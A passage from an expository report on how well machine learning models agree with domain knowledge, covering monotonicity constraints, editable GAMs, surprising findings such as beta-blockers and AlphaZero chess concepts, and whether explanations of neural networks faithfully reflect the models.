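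*RULEM* introduces two indices of justifiability, which measure as a percentage how far a model satisfies its monotonicity constraints. On 14 public datasets, the original rule sets averaged 92.66% on one index and 91.28% on the other, but the lowest scores were 34.44% and 40.1%. Ordinary rule learning therefore agreed with the constraints most of the time, but the average was not a reliable guide to any single rule set.

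The repair reduced accuracy only slightly. With Ripper, a well-known rule learner, the median change in the percentage of correct predictions was zero and the average change was −0.66%. But the repair added five rules on average, making the rule sets significantly larger. Adding five rules to a list of six nearly doubles what the user has to read. In the dementia study, by contrast, applying constraints during learning made the rules slightly shorter. A program that respects the constraints from the start can look for a different short model instead of having to patch an existing one.

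### The prostate cancer study

The most detailed recent test of constrained training is *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (Vallon, Overman and colleagues, 2025). Its models predicted whether patients with prostate cancer would be alive ten years after surgery or radiation therapy, using 23 inputs that included age, income in the patient's area, treatment and several measures of how advanced the cancer was. The data came from a national American cancer registry and covered 85,432 patients diagnosed in 2004 or 2005, 74.9% of whom survived ten years.

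To obtain the constraints, the researchers sent a survey to five clinicians. It asked how an increase in each input would affect the chance of survival if everything else stayed the same. They kept inputs for which most of the clinicians expected a steady rise or a steady fall, and discussed these with their main clinical collaborator. Nine remained, and for all nine survival should never improve as the value rises:

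- age at diagnosis and a score for other illnesses
- the T, N and M stages, which describe the original tumour, nearby lymph nodes and distant spread
- the overall stage group
- the level of PSA, a protein that doctors measure in the blood
- the primary and secondary Gleason patterns, which describe how abnormal the cancer cells look

The condition that everything else stays the same is hard to meet for some of these inputs. Doctors work out the stage group from the T, N and M stages, so a patient whose cancer has spread to the lymph nodes cannot normally stay in an early stage group. For such inputs, the clinicians were judging patients who could hardly exist.

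The researchers trained XGBoost models with and without the nine constraints. When trained on all 68,345 patients in the training set, both models had an AUC of 0.77 on the 17,087 test patients. Without constraints, the curves for the T stage, PSA and the secondary Gleason pattern went up and down where clinicians expected a steady fall. This happened even at values that many patients had, so a lack of data cannot explain all of it. With constraints, the curves fell as expected.

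The researchers then repeated the comparison with 18 smaller training set sizes, from 100 to 8,000 patients. For each size, they drew 300 random samples and trained both kinds of model on each sample. The constrained models did better with 100 or 200 patients. From 300 patients upwards, the two kinds performed about equally well on AUC and on average precision, another common measure of ranking.

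The two models had equal scores but made different predictions. Vallon and colleagues measured the average difference between the models' predicted chances of survival, how often the models disagreed about which of two patients was more likely to survive, and how differently they weighed the inputs. All three differences were largest with small training sets and shrank as the sets grew, but they levelled off above zero. We would expect this from underspecification, and it leaves room to add constraints without measurably lowering the score.

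That room is limited. When the researchers reversed all nine constraints, so that a more advanced cancer had to improve predicted survival, the models did significantly worse at every training size. But they reversed all nine together, and one wrong constraint among eight good ones might have made too little difference to notice.

### Could clinicians tell the models apart?

Vallon and colleagues also ran a randomized experiment in which six clinicians each compared predictions for 36 patients, 216 in total. For each patient, a clinician saw two bar charts in random order, one from a constrained model and one from an unconstrained model, and chose the better prediction. The clinicians did not know how the models differed. Each chart showed the five inputs with the largest SHAP values. These values divide a prediction among all the inputs, giving each a positive or negative share.

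The researchers trained the models on only 400 patients, a size at which the two kinds perform similarly but behave differently. They also chose pairs of models that differed more than most, and half of the patients came from the quarter with the largest differences. In these favourable conditions, the clinicians chose the constrained model 47.7% of the time (95% confidence interval 41.2% to 54.2%). They were no more confident when they chose it (2.62 out of 5) than when they chose the other (2.65).

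In these results, clinicians chose the constrained model more often when the two sets of SHAP values were further apart. Each extra unit of distance multiplied the odds by about 1.34 (*p* = 0.031). The researchers take this as first evidence that clinicians' choices could one day serve as feedback for training such models.

That conclusion seems too generous. The average distance was about 5, and ignoring differences between the pairs of models, the estimate implies that clinicians chose the constrained model about 61% of the time at a distance of 7 and 33% at a distance of 3. If they had simply found small differences hard to judge, they should have chosen it close to 50% of the time at a distance of 3. The result needs repeating with more than six clinicians before anyone relies on it.

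The charts may also have been poorly suited to showing monotonicity violations. Such a violation involves two values of an input, such as a better predicted survival at stage T3 than at stage T2. A chart for one patient at stage T3 shows how much that stage contributes to his prediction, but not what T2 would have contributed, so even a clinician who knew exactly what the curve should look like could have no way to spot the mistake. The researchers concede that the charts might not fully capture the differences. Pazzani and colleagues had shown their neurologists whole sets of rules, where a condition in the wrong direction is visible, which may be why those experts did prefer the constrained versions.

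### Learning coherent rules

A program with constraints on direction can still combine conditions that seem unrelated. To address this, Gabriel, Paulheim and Janssen (2014), in *Learning Semantically Coherent Rules*, changed a standard procedure that learns one rule, sets aside the cases it covers and repeats this on the rest. Their version also takes into account whether the conditions in a rule are related in meaning.

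Mahya and Fürnkranz, in *Extraction of Semantically Coherent Rules from Interpretable Models* (2025), start from models that already exist. They turn the trees of a random forest into a pool of rules and assemble a new, more coherent set from the conditions in it. Their program scores each candidate rule by

(1 − *α*) × (quality of prediction) + *α* × (coherence),

where the user sets *α* between 0 and 1. Coherence is the average similarity between the inputs in the rule. To calculate it, the program places the inputs in a hierarchy of concepts taken from two public databases, WordNet and ConceptNet. The similarity of two inputs is twice the depth of their closest shared ancestor, divided by the sum of their own depths. If "marital status" and "relationship" are both at depth 4 and share an ancestor at depth 3, their similarity is 6/8, or 0.75. If the closest ancestor that "marital status"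 shares with "capital gain" is at depth 1, theirs is 2/8, or 0.25.

With *α* = 0.8, a rule that scores 0.9 for prediction and 0.25 for coherence gets 0.38 overall, while one that scores 0.7 for prediction and 0.75 for coherence gets 0.74. Despite this strong preference for coherence, the results on four public datasets do not show a large loss of accuracy.

| Dataset | Accuracy, random forest | Accuracy, *α* = 0 | Accuracy, *α* = 0.8 | Coherence, random forest | Coherence, *α* = 0.8 |
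|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis | 0.787 | 0.780 | 0.778 | 0.162 | 0.381 |
| Income | 0.827 | 0.815 | 0.803 | 0.137 | 0.383 |
| Heart disease | 0.833 | 0.796 | 0.800 | 0.069 | 0.145 |
| Titanic survival | 0.759 | 0.697 | 0.719 | 0.129 | 0.221 |

The coherent rules are about 1 to 4 percentage points less accurate than the random forest. (For hepatitis, the paper's summary gives different accuracies, 0.901 and 0.872, which would make the loss 2.9 points.) Much of this loss is already present at *α* = 0, where the score ignores coherence. It seems to come mainly from condensing a forest into a small set of rules, such as 34,553 rules into 30 for the income data. Raising *α* from 0 to 0.8 lowers accuracy by 1.2 points for income, barely changes it for hepatitis, and raises it for the other two datasets. The figures fluctuate between settings, so differences of a point or two may be chance.

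Mahya and Fürnkranz did not ask any users whether the new rules were easier to understand or accept. An expert might also object to some of the rules. One predicts a low income for people who are white, are at most 38 and have limited capital gains and losses. An economist would probably ask why being white should count towards a low income, since white Americans earn more than average. The distance between concepts in a hierarchy cannot reflect that objection, because it does not depend on the direction of an effect.

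### Editing a finished GAM

Experts can correct a GAM more directly, because each input has its own curve. The asthma term in the pneumonia model has two values, one for patients with asthma and one for everyone else. An expert can delete the term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Caruana and colleagues regard this as one of the main advantages of such models in medicine.

Deleting the asthma term is simple, and raises the predicted risk of an otherwise average patient with asthma from about 8.9% to 10.9%. But the model then treats asthma as harmless, and the doctors believed it is a serious danger. If they redraw the term so that asthma doubles the odds, the predicted risk becomes about 19.7%. If they choose 1.5 times the odds instead, it becomes about 15.5%. They can't tell from the records which number is right. The edited term is an expert's estimate, although it looks the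 same on the plot as the terms learned from thousands of patients.

GAM Changer, an editing tool that Zijie Wang, Caruana and colleagues released in 2022, lets a user select a stretch of a curve in a web browser and move it, flatten it or make it monotone. It shows how each edit affects the model's accuracy and keeps a history of changes. Users can check the accuracy to catch clumsy edits, but they can't use it to confirm a good one, since correcting the asthma term will lower accuracy on records with the same treatment effect.

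Other inputs may also carry the effect of asthma. Suppose that in the invented hospital, 900 of the 1,000 asthmatic patients have an inhaler on record and nobody else does. An analyst who distrusts the asthma column removes it and retrains the model. The 900 patients with inhalers still die at a rate of 5%, and the 9,100 without them at a rate of 9.9%. The new model therefore predicts a 5% risk for nine out of ten asthmatic patients, as before. It is also harder to correct, because a doctor looking for asthma will no longer find it in the list of inputs.

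It is safer to keep the asthma column during training, so that it absorbs as much of the effect as possible, and edit its curve afterwards. The effect may still be split between asthma and inhalers, so the expert has to check both. If the model has terms for pairs of inputs, she must check those too, because editing the asthma curve doesn't change a combined term for asthma and age.

Constraints during training have the same weakness. If a constraint stops asthma from lowering the predicted risk but allows inhaler use to lower it, training will fit the data through inhaler use instead. The documentation of InterpretML, an open-source package for GAMs made of small trees, warns about this and generally recommends making a curve monotone after training. The package does this by finding the monotone curve closest to the learned one, so the user can compare the two and see the correction. However,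 constrained training may lose less accuracy because it lets the other curves adjust to the constraint.

### What agreement costs in accuracy

The results so far suggest that a model can be made to agree with domain knowledge with little loss of accuracy, but an older comparison is much less encouraging. Ben-David, Sterling and Tran (2009), in *Adding monotonicity to learning algorithms may impair their accuracy*, tested eight classifiers on 15 real datasets with ordered classes, such as poor, fair and good. The five classifiers designed to use that order had no meaningful statistical advantage over the corresponding ordinary classifiers. Those that guaranteed monotone predictions had no meaningful advantage even over a classifier based on the majority class, which uses no information about the individual case.

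The finding is hard to reconcile with the prostate study unless the constraints or the methods differ in some important way, and both probably do. Vallon and colleagues constrained only nine of their 23 inputs, which they chose because most of the clinicians agreed about them. Many earlier methods, as Daniels and Velikova complained in 2003, required the whole dataset to be monotone, which noisy real data usually are not. Requiring a program to be monotone in every input, including some where the assumption is false, makes an accurate model much harder to find. XGBoost can also combine hundreds of trees, so having to reject a split in one tree has little effect on its accuracy.

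Altendorf and colleagues mention earlier work in which monotonicity constraints made decision trees less accurate but simpler and easier to understand. A user might accept the loss of accuracy, since the constraints would improve both syntactic and epistemic interpretability.

The best argument that constraints improve accuracy applies when data are scarce. Suppose each of nine inputs can either raise or lower a risk. There are 2⁹, or 512, combinations of directions, and a small sample will often fit a wrong one best by chance. Nine correct constraints, one for each input, leave only the right combination, so the data are needed only to estimate the sizes of the effects.

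Altendorf and colleagues tested this with between 1 and 50 training cases on five public datasets: fuel consumption, diabetes, breast cancer diagnosis, survival after breast cancer surgery, and the acceptability of cars. They took the constraints from common knowledge and earlier publications without looking at the data, and repeated each test 50 times. The Bayesian networks with constraints were at least as accurate as the same networks without them at nearly all sample sizes. For fuel consumption, the constraints helped most when the inputs had more than two levels, which gives a program more ways to make mistakes.

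With very few cases, however, the two versions often tied, so some of the advantage over simpler methods came from the networks' structure, which the researchers had also based on domain knowledge. They had started with ten datasets and dropped five because the networks were too difficult to fit. The prostate study, which had a much larger test set, supports the same general conclusion. Constraints helped with 100 and 200 patients and made no difference after that.

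Data on breast cancer surgery show what can happen when the imposed knowledge does not fit. Altendorf and colleagues expected survival to be less likely for older patients and those with more affected lymph nodes, and more likely after recent operations. In the data, both younger and older patients had a high chance of survival, and after the researchers split each of the three inputs into two levels, none was related to the outcome on its own. Always predicting survival, which is right for 225 of the 306 patients, did very well compared with the constrained networks at every sample size up to 50. The researchers concluded that their assumptions were wrong. Those assumptions included the structure of the network, so the result doesn't show how much the constraints contributed to the poor performance.

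Errors of this kind did more harm when the margin was larger. A constrained network with a margin of zero can predict no effect when the data contradict the expected direction, but one with a positive margin must predict an effect in that direction, however many cases contradict it. The networks with margins did well in some of the smallest samples but improved more slowly as the data grew, so a strong assumption is most useful when there is little data to test it.

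### Agreement by construction

A constrained model will agree with the experts whether or not they are right. If a hospital requires predicted survival to fall as PSA rises, the falling curve it later publishes is not evidence that survival actually falls as PSA rises. In the prostate models with the reversed constraint, the curves rose just as reliably. A doctor at another hospital who sees only the published curve could easily mistake the assumption for a finding, and might then cite the model to justify the same constraint.

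To show whether the data support the constraints, an analyst can publish the constrained and unconstrained curves together, along with the accuracy of both models and of a third with the constraints reversed. If the reversed model is much worse, as it was for prostate cancer, the data support the experts' expectations at least on the whole. Testing a single constraint would require reversing it alone, and even then correlated inputs might compensate for the change.

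Some of this evidence remains visible in the constrained model. Where the data contradict a monotonicity constraint, the closest permitted curve is often flat, just as the constrained model of the invented hospital gave both groups the same risk. A long flat stretch may mean that the input has no effect over that range, or that the constraint has flattened an effect in the opposite direction. The reader needs the unconstrained curve to tell which.

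## When a model and domain knowledge disagree, which is wrong?

Comparing the constrained and unconstrained curves shows where the data contradict the experts, but not which is right. Someone who always sides with the experts will never correct their mistaken beliefs, and the field's original purpose was to find new things. In 1996 Usama Fayyad and colleagues defined knowledge discovery in databases, now usually called data mining, as the search for "valid, novel, potentially useful, and ultimately understandable patterns in data". Fürnkranz and colleagues begin their paper with this definition.

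Experts can learn something new from a model that satisfies every constraint. If they believe only that risk rises with age, they can learn from the model's curve how steeply it rises. The conflict arises when a new finding contradicts what they believe.

### Surprise as a merit

Silberschatz and Tuzhilin (1995), in *On Subjective Measures of Interestingness in Knowledge Discovery*, wanted to help users who had more patterns than they could read. They proposed that a pattern interests a user either because she can act on it or because it is unexpected, meaning it contradicts her beliefs.

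Their example is a university where students rate each course and its instructor. The head of a department is 85% sure that instructors usually get higher ratings than their courses. A new report gives an instructor 5.8 and the course 5.2. If such a report has a probability of 0.62 when her belief is true and 0.42 when it is false, her confidence should rise to

0.85 × 0.62 / (0.85 × 0.62 + 0.15 × 0.42) ≈ 0.89.

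If the two ratings are swapped, the probabilities swap too, and her confidence falls to 0.79. Silberschatz and Tuzhilin measure how interesting a pattern is by how much it changes the degree of belief, relative to the old value. The change is about 5% for the report that confirms her belief and 7% for the one that contradicts it. They prove that, under a symmetry assumption, evidence against a belief someone already favours is always at least as interesting as evidence for it.

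A pattern that contradicts domain knowledge therefore scores high on unexpectedness and low on justifiability. The measures are compatible because a high unexpectedness score means only that somebody should investigate the pattern. Silberschatz and Tuzhilin recommend checking the data when a pattern contradicts a belief that the user is willing to revise.

They also allow for hard beliefs, which the user will not revise regardless of the data. For example, if more students answered the survey than enrolled in the course, the records must be wrong. A hard constraint on a model protects a belief too, but the user rejects the model instead of the data. Refusing to revise a belief is reasonable for arithmetic, but few medical beliefs are that certain.

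### How likely is a surprise to be true?

Suppose a doctor reads in a model that a drug she considers harmful lowers the risk of death. Before seeing the data, she would have given this a 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19. Suppose also that the data are ten times likelier if the relationship is real than if it isn't. Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

(1/19) × 10 = 10/19.

Odds of 10 to 19 are a probability of 10/29, or about 34%. She should now take the idea much more seriously, but it is still more likely false than true. The result depends heavily on her starting point.

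| Chance before the data | Chance after data that are ten times likelier if the relationship is real | How many times likelier the data must be for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 1 |
| 20% | 71% | 4 |
| 5% | 34% | 19 |
| 1% | 9% | 99 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 999 |

Two experts can read the same curve, reason correctly and still disagree about whether to believe it if one started by giving it a 20% chance of being right and the other 1%. A hard constraint gives any curve that violates it a starting chance of zero, which no amount of data can raise.

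The number of relationships searched to find the surprising one also matters. The factor of ten could come from a statistical test that 50% of real relationships and 5% of false ones pass. Suppose a program searches many candidate relationships, exactly five of which are real.

| Relationships searched | Real ones that pass, on average | Others that pass, on average | Share of passing relationships that are real |
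|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 4.75 | 34% |
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 49.75 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 2.5 | 499.75 | 0.5% |

The share falls because the wider searches add only false candidates. If a search ten times as wide also contained ten times as many real surprises, the share would stay at 34%. But a wider search usually doesn't contain that many, because people tend to examine the most likely candidates first, and a program that checks every pair of 50 inputs must include many unlikely ones.

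A stricter test can compensate. If five of 1,000 candidate relationships are real, and the test passes one in five of the real ones but only one in 10,000 of the others, a search will on average find one real relationship and 0.1 false ones. About 91% of its findings will be real, but it will miss four of the five real relationships.

These calculations deal with patterns that arise by chance. They help less with the asthma effect, which is hard to explain as chance but easy to explain by intensive care. The records would look much the same if asthma itself protected patients. The data are therefore about equally likely under either explanation, so they barely change the odds between the two.

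### The beta-blocker case

Experts can be wrong even about something that looks basic. Beta-blockers are drugs that reduce the effect of adrenaline and related stress hormones on the heart. Textbooks around 1970 said that they make the heart contract less forcefully and beat more slowly, and that they lower blood pressure. In heart failure the heart already pumps too weakly, so giving these patients a beta-blocker seemed an obvious mistake. According to *Finn Waagstein and the paradigm shift in the treatment of heart failure* (Lorenz and Ravens, 2025), a medical student who suggested it in the 1960s would have failed the pharmacology exam.

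Finn Waagstein, a young cardiologist in Gothenburg, had reason to doubt the textbooks because he had taken part in experiments in which cutting off part of the blood supply to rat hearts released large amounts of stress hormones. He thought beta-blockers might protect a human heart from the same excess. In 1972 he tried small doses on a patient with severe heart failure whom nothing else had helped. The patient's heart rate fell from 120 to 70 beats per minute, and the fluid in the lungs began to clear within minutes.

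Waagstein and his colleagues then gave seven patients with advanced heart failure a beta-blocker alongside their usual drugs, for an average of 5.4 months. All seven improved. Other cardiologists called the team insane and irresponsible, and dismissed such improvements as spontaneous recovery. Results from seven patients without a comparison group could not rule that out, so the team ran a small study in which they stopped the drug and later resumed it. Patients improved on the drug, got worse without it and improved again when they resumed it, a pattern that spontaneous recovery is unlikely to explain.

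*Landmark clinical trials shaping contemporary guideline-directed medical therapy for heart failure* recounts that beta-blockers remained contraindicated in heart failure until the late 1990s, when large trials tested them. CIBIS-II, a European trial, randomly assigned 2,647 patients to the beta-blocker bisoprolol or a placebo. Over an average of 1.3 years, 17.3% of the placebo group died, compared with 11.8% of the bisoprolol group. The organizers stopped the trial early because the benefit was clear, according to *Milestones in Heart Failure*. *The prognostic impact of beta blockers in ischemic heart failure* reports that in MERIT-HF, a trial of metoprolol with 3,991 patients, 11.0% of the placebo group died within a year, compared with 7.2% of the metoprolol group.

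The textbooks were right that beta-blockers can weaken the heartbeat. This is presumably why Waagstein kept insisting that doctors raise the dose slowly. Patients in CIBIS-II started on 1.25 milligrams a day and went up to at most 10. The mistake was to infer from the immediate effect that the drugs would do harm over months and years.

The new belief has exceptions too. Another beta-blocker, bucindolol, did not significantly reduce deaths, and Lorenz and Ravens call the benefit questionable in patients whose hearts still pump out a normal share of their blood with each beat. A constraint that beta-blockers lower the risk of death in heart failure would therefore be too broad, even today.

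### What a constraint from the old textbook would have hidden

An unconstrained model trained on records that matched the results of CIBIS-II would predict a risk of 17.3% without the drug and 11.8% with it. If a constraint from the old textbook required that taking a beta-blocker never lower the predicted risk in heart failure, the best permitted prediction would be 14.5% for everyone. The constrained model would get a perfect score for justifiability on this point, and the unconstrained one would have a violation.

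The constraint hides a difference of 55 deaths per 1,000 patients, but it raises the average squared error by only about 0.6%. An analyst who assumes a constraint is harmless when it barely reduces accuracy would have kept this one.

In practice, the records of the time could hardly have contained the pattern. Doctors rarely gave beta-blockers to patients with heart failure, and trials of the drugs after heart attacks excluded people with severe failure. The belief kept doctors from collecting the data that could have corrected it. If a few doctors had prescribed the drugs anyway, they might well have chosen their healthiest patients. A model that showed a benefit would then have been open to the same objection as the asthma rule, and an expert would have rejected both, wrongly in the case of beta-blockers.

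### Chess ideas that grandmasters had missed

Disagreements between a model and domain knowledge are easier to settle in chess, because people can play out the moves and see who wins. Chess programs have played better than any human for many years, so we should start out thinking a program's surprising move is much more likely to be right than a surprising curve in a medical model.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas that a program uses and people don't, and tried to teach them to grandmasters. AlphaZero is a program from Google DeepMind that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. Its neural network converts each position into a long list of numbers, *z*. The researchers represented a concept as another list, *v*, that gives a higher total when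 multiplied with the positions AlphaZero steers towards than with those along a worse line of play:

*v* · *z*(preferred) ≥ *v* · *z*(worse).

This must hold at each step of the line. For concepts that consist of avoiding something, the inequality is reversed. Among the lists that satisfy the condition, the method favours one of mostly zeros, to leave out irrelevant information.

Many of the resulting concepts were familiar or applied to only a single position, so the researchers filtered them. For each concept, they found positions that illustrated it. They then found an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same best move as the final version in fewer than 20% of those positions. They trained this weaker version on some of the positions and tested it on others, to see whether the concept could help another player. This eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They then kept a concept only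 if they could reconstruct it better from AlphaZero's games than from games by human grandmasters, which removed 27.1% of the rest. Together, the two filters would leave about 17 of 1,000 candidates.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each worked on three or four of the remaining concepts. They solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated.

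| Grandmaster | Solved before studying AlphaZero's moves | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they rose from 25% to 47%. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved his bishop to a sensible central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, let a pawn chase it away, and then retreated to the grandmaster's square. This apparently pointless detour lures the pawn forward and weakens the black king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. Without the pawn move, the sacrifice loses. A queen is usually counted as nine points and a bishop and knight together as six, so the plan violates one of the first principles beginners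 learn. The principle is a good soft constraint, but as a hard constraint it would have ruled out the best plan.

Schut and colleagues call the study, which had only four players, a proof of concept. The later puzzles may have been easier, or the grandmasters may have just learned to look for strange moves. The researchers trained some of the weaker versions of AlphaZero on random positions from its games to check for a general effect of this kind, but they made no such comparison for the grandmasters. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, but its standard error of 0.12 seems too small. Scores rose in eight cases, stayed the same in three and fell in two, for a net gain of 11 puzzles, which implies a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is still unlikely to be due to chance, but it is less certain than the paper suggests.

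Some evidence suggests that another strong chess network also departs from human ideas. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the network's early layers, but with only 50 to 65% in its deeper layers. The deeper layers may contain better ideas than ours, or the same ideas in a form that is harder to detect.

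### How to tell a discovery from an artefact

The easiest check is to find out where the data came from, including who recorded each value, what a zero means and which people are missing. This sometimes resolves the disagreement in an afternoon. For example, the early beta-blocker trials excluded patients with severe heart failure, so they are not evidence that the drugs help or harm those patients.

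Data from another site can rule out chance and local recording habits. If a second, independent dataset is also ten times as likely under the surprising relationship, the doctor's 34% probability rises to 84%. But if both hospitals treat patients the same way, treatment can produce the same misleading pattern in both datasets, so a hospital that treats patients differently is more informative. In the earlier invented example, asthma seemed to lower or raise the risk depending on how many asthmatic patients went to intensive care. When an effect changes direction between hospitals, the analyst should suspect that differences in treatment are the cause.

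A causal analysis tries to separate the effect of a disease from the effect of its treatment. The simplest version compares patients who received the same care. Suppose the invented hospital sends 800 of its 1,000 asthmatic patients to intensive care, where 40 die, and 40 of the other 200 die at home. The overall risk of death for asthmatic patients is 8%, lower than the 10% for patients without asthma. Among patients who stay at home, the risk is 20% with asthma and 10% without, so asthma increases the risk when care is the same.

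This works only if the doctors' choice does not depend on how ill the patients are. If they send home only the mildest cases, and 8% of those die, asthma will again look protective. If every asthmatic patient goes to intensive care, there are no asthmatic patients at home to compare.

An experiment avoids both problems, because chance decides who gets the treatment. In CIBIS-II, the patients on bisoprolol were no healthier at the start, on average, than those on placebo, so the trial could show what ordinary records could not. But it would be unethical to send asthmatic patients with pneumonia home at random to see how many die. Experiments also need people who think the idea is worth testing. Drug companies hesitated to fund Waagstein because they worried about beta-blockers' reputation as a treatment for high blood pressure. An idea that experts consider very unlikely may therefore go untested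 for a long time, even if it is true.

### Can a model that contradicts experts be useful?

Fürnkranz and colleagues claim that a model that disagrees with the user's prior knowledge will have little pragmatic value to that user. This is hard to maintain because they also classify interestingness as a pragmatic term, and a pattern can be interesting precisely because it contradicts a belief.

Silberschatz and Tuzhilin treat surprise and usefulness for action as independent in general. If only 8% of students answer a survey that 60 to 90% normally answer, the head of department will be surprised but can do nothing about it. Another set of high ratings for a good teacher will not surprise her, but she can use it to nominate him for an award. They add that people can probably act on most unexpected patterns. They give no data for this claim, which is the opposite of what Fürnkranz and colleagues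 assume.

The beta-blocker case supports the claim in one respect. For two decades, most cardiologists made little use of Waagstein's findings because they didn't believe them. If pragmatic value means what a user will do with a result, conflict with the user's beliefs often reduces it. But the findings would have served the cardiologists' purpose, since the drugs could have kept some of their patients alive.

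A surprising relationship can also be valuable before anyone believes it. Suppose a drug will save five lives per 100 patients if the relationship is real and cost five per 100 if it isn't. At a 34% chance that it is real, giving the drug to 1,000 patients will cost about 16 lives on average, so a doctor should not prescribe it on the strength of the model. A trial that gives it to 1,000 patients has the same expected cost. But if the trial gives the right answer and 100,000 later patients could take the drug, it will save about 1,700 lives on average. (A real trial would start with fewer patients and stop if they did badly.)

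The claim is more reasonable for a model that people will apply directly, such as one a hospital uses to decide which pneumonia patients to send home. If the experts' initial doubts are justified, most surprising findings are false, and acting on a false one can kill people. A chess player who tries a surprising move in training risks only losing a game, so she can explore ideas that she thinks are probably wrong.

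## Does the distinction hold for neural networks and language models?

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves could not read the program itself. A neural network turns an input into a prediction by multiplying and adding millions or billions of stored numbers, and nobody can work out its prediction for a new case by reading those numbers. People instead read an explanation of a single prediction, or a description researchers have pieced together of how the network works.

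For neural networks and language models, the distinction between syntactic and epistemic interpretability still applies, but to the explanation rather than the model itself. Suppose a hospital's network predicts that a pneumonia patient is at high risk, and the explanation given is that she has asthma. The doctor understands this explanation and agrees with it. But if the network lowers its risk estimate for patients with asthma, and rated this patient as high-risk only because she is 88, the doctor has learned nothing about the network. An explanation's agreement with domain knowledge is evidence about the model only to the extent that the explanation is faithful to the model. This is barely an issue with a GAM, because the doctor reads the same curves that the computer adds up to make the prediction.

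### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. Their example of plausibility without faithfulness is a program with a component that learned to write explanations from examples written by people. Its explanations may well be convincing, but nothing ensures that they reflect what the rest of the program computed. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that the worst case may be a judge relying on such an explanation of a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend.

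Their use of "plausibility" is close to this report's. In the experiments by Fürnkranz and colleagues, though, each rule was itself the model, so people who accepted the rule also accepted the model. With a network, a user can accept an explanation that has little to do with the model. Neither sense of the word means agreement with domain knowledge. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) makes this explicit by defining an explanation as plausible if it is convincing, whether or not the model's prediction was correct.

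Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need an explanation. They also argue that an explanation can help users make better decisions without being faithful. They imagine a program that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users will trust the answers with highlighted words and do better at their task, although the highlights are unrelated to how the program reached its answers.

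Tests of faithfulness compare the explanation with the network's behaviour. One test is to delete the words that the explanation marks as important and check whether the prediction changes. If the explanation is itself a small model, such as a decision tree, researchers can count how often it gives the same answer as the network. If the two agree in 90 of 100 cases, someone who applies the tree perfectly will still mispredict the network's answer in the other ten. A comprehensibility score would count these errors as that person's mistakes, even though they come from the tree.

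Each test relies on an assumption. For instance, counting matching answers can show that the tree reasons like the network, but only if models with the same predictions always reason the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg don't expect anyone to find a strictly faithful explanation, since an explanation simplifies the model. They propose grading faithfulness by task and type of input. They also want researchers to test claims that a method is "inherently interpretable". Attention weights, which show how strongly a network draws on each word, were thought to be inherently interpretable until several studies questioned this.

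Six years later, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because researchers can only assess it indirectly and their conclusions can vary between tasks and models. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found that more convincing explanations tended to be more faithful, but it used a small sample and relied on another language model, GPT-4o, to judge how convincing they were. Larger models tended to write better explanations, so the correlation may only mean that better models score higher on both measures. It doesn't show that the more convincing of two explanations from the same model is the more faithful one.

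### Accurate orbits and nonsensical forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts the orbits of planets has also learned the physics behind them. Johannes Kepler could predict orbits very precisely in the 17th century from geometric patterns such as ellipses. Isaac Newton later derived those patterns from laws that also apply to other problems. According to Newton, the force between a planet and its sun is

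*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant.

The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a network to predict each planet's next position from its earlier positions. On new solar systems, its predictions were nearly perfect (R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect). For predictions one step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of assuming the planet stays where it is.

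They then trained the network further on examples of forces and had it predict the size of the force in other cases. To summarize these predictions, they used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They repeated this for five random samples, which they call galaxies.

| Sample | Formula that fits the network's predictions, up to a constant factor | Depends on distance? |
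|---|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1 / sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/*r* + *m*₂) | Yes |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)) | No |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / *m*₁)) | No |
| 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) | Yes |
| 5 | cos(cos(*e*^*m*₂)) | No |

These formulas can be evaluated with a calculator, but a physicist would reject them. The three that ignore distance can only give values between 0.54 and 1, so the strongest force would be less than twice the weakest. The average distances of the simulated orbits ranged from 0.3 to 42 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. By Newton's law, if the masses are equal, the force at the shortest of these distances is 19,600 times the force at the longest. The fourth formula gives the force a negative size at some distances, which is meaningless.

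Symbolic regression itself can find the right law. As a control, the researchers gave a simple program the true masses, positions and velocities and had it predict the forces. Symbolic regression on the program's predictions produced Newton's law in all five samples.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the network, which received only positions. A planet is so much lighter than its sun that its mass barely affects its orbit, so the network could hardly have inferred the mass, or the size of the force, from the orbit alone. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by including two observations from each test system in the additional training. The masses stay the same within a system, so the network then only had to infer how the force varies with distance.

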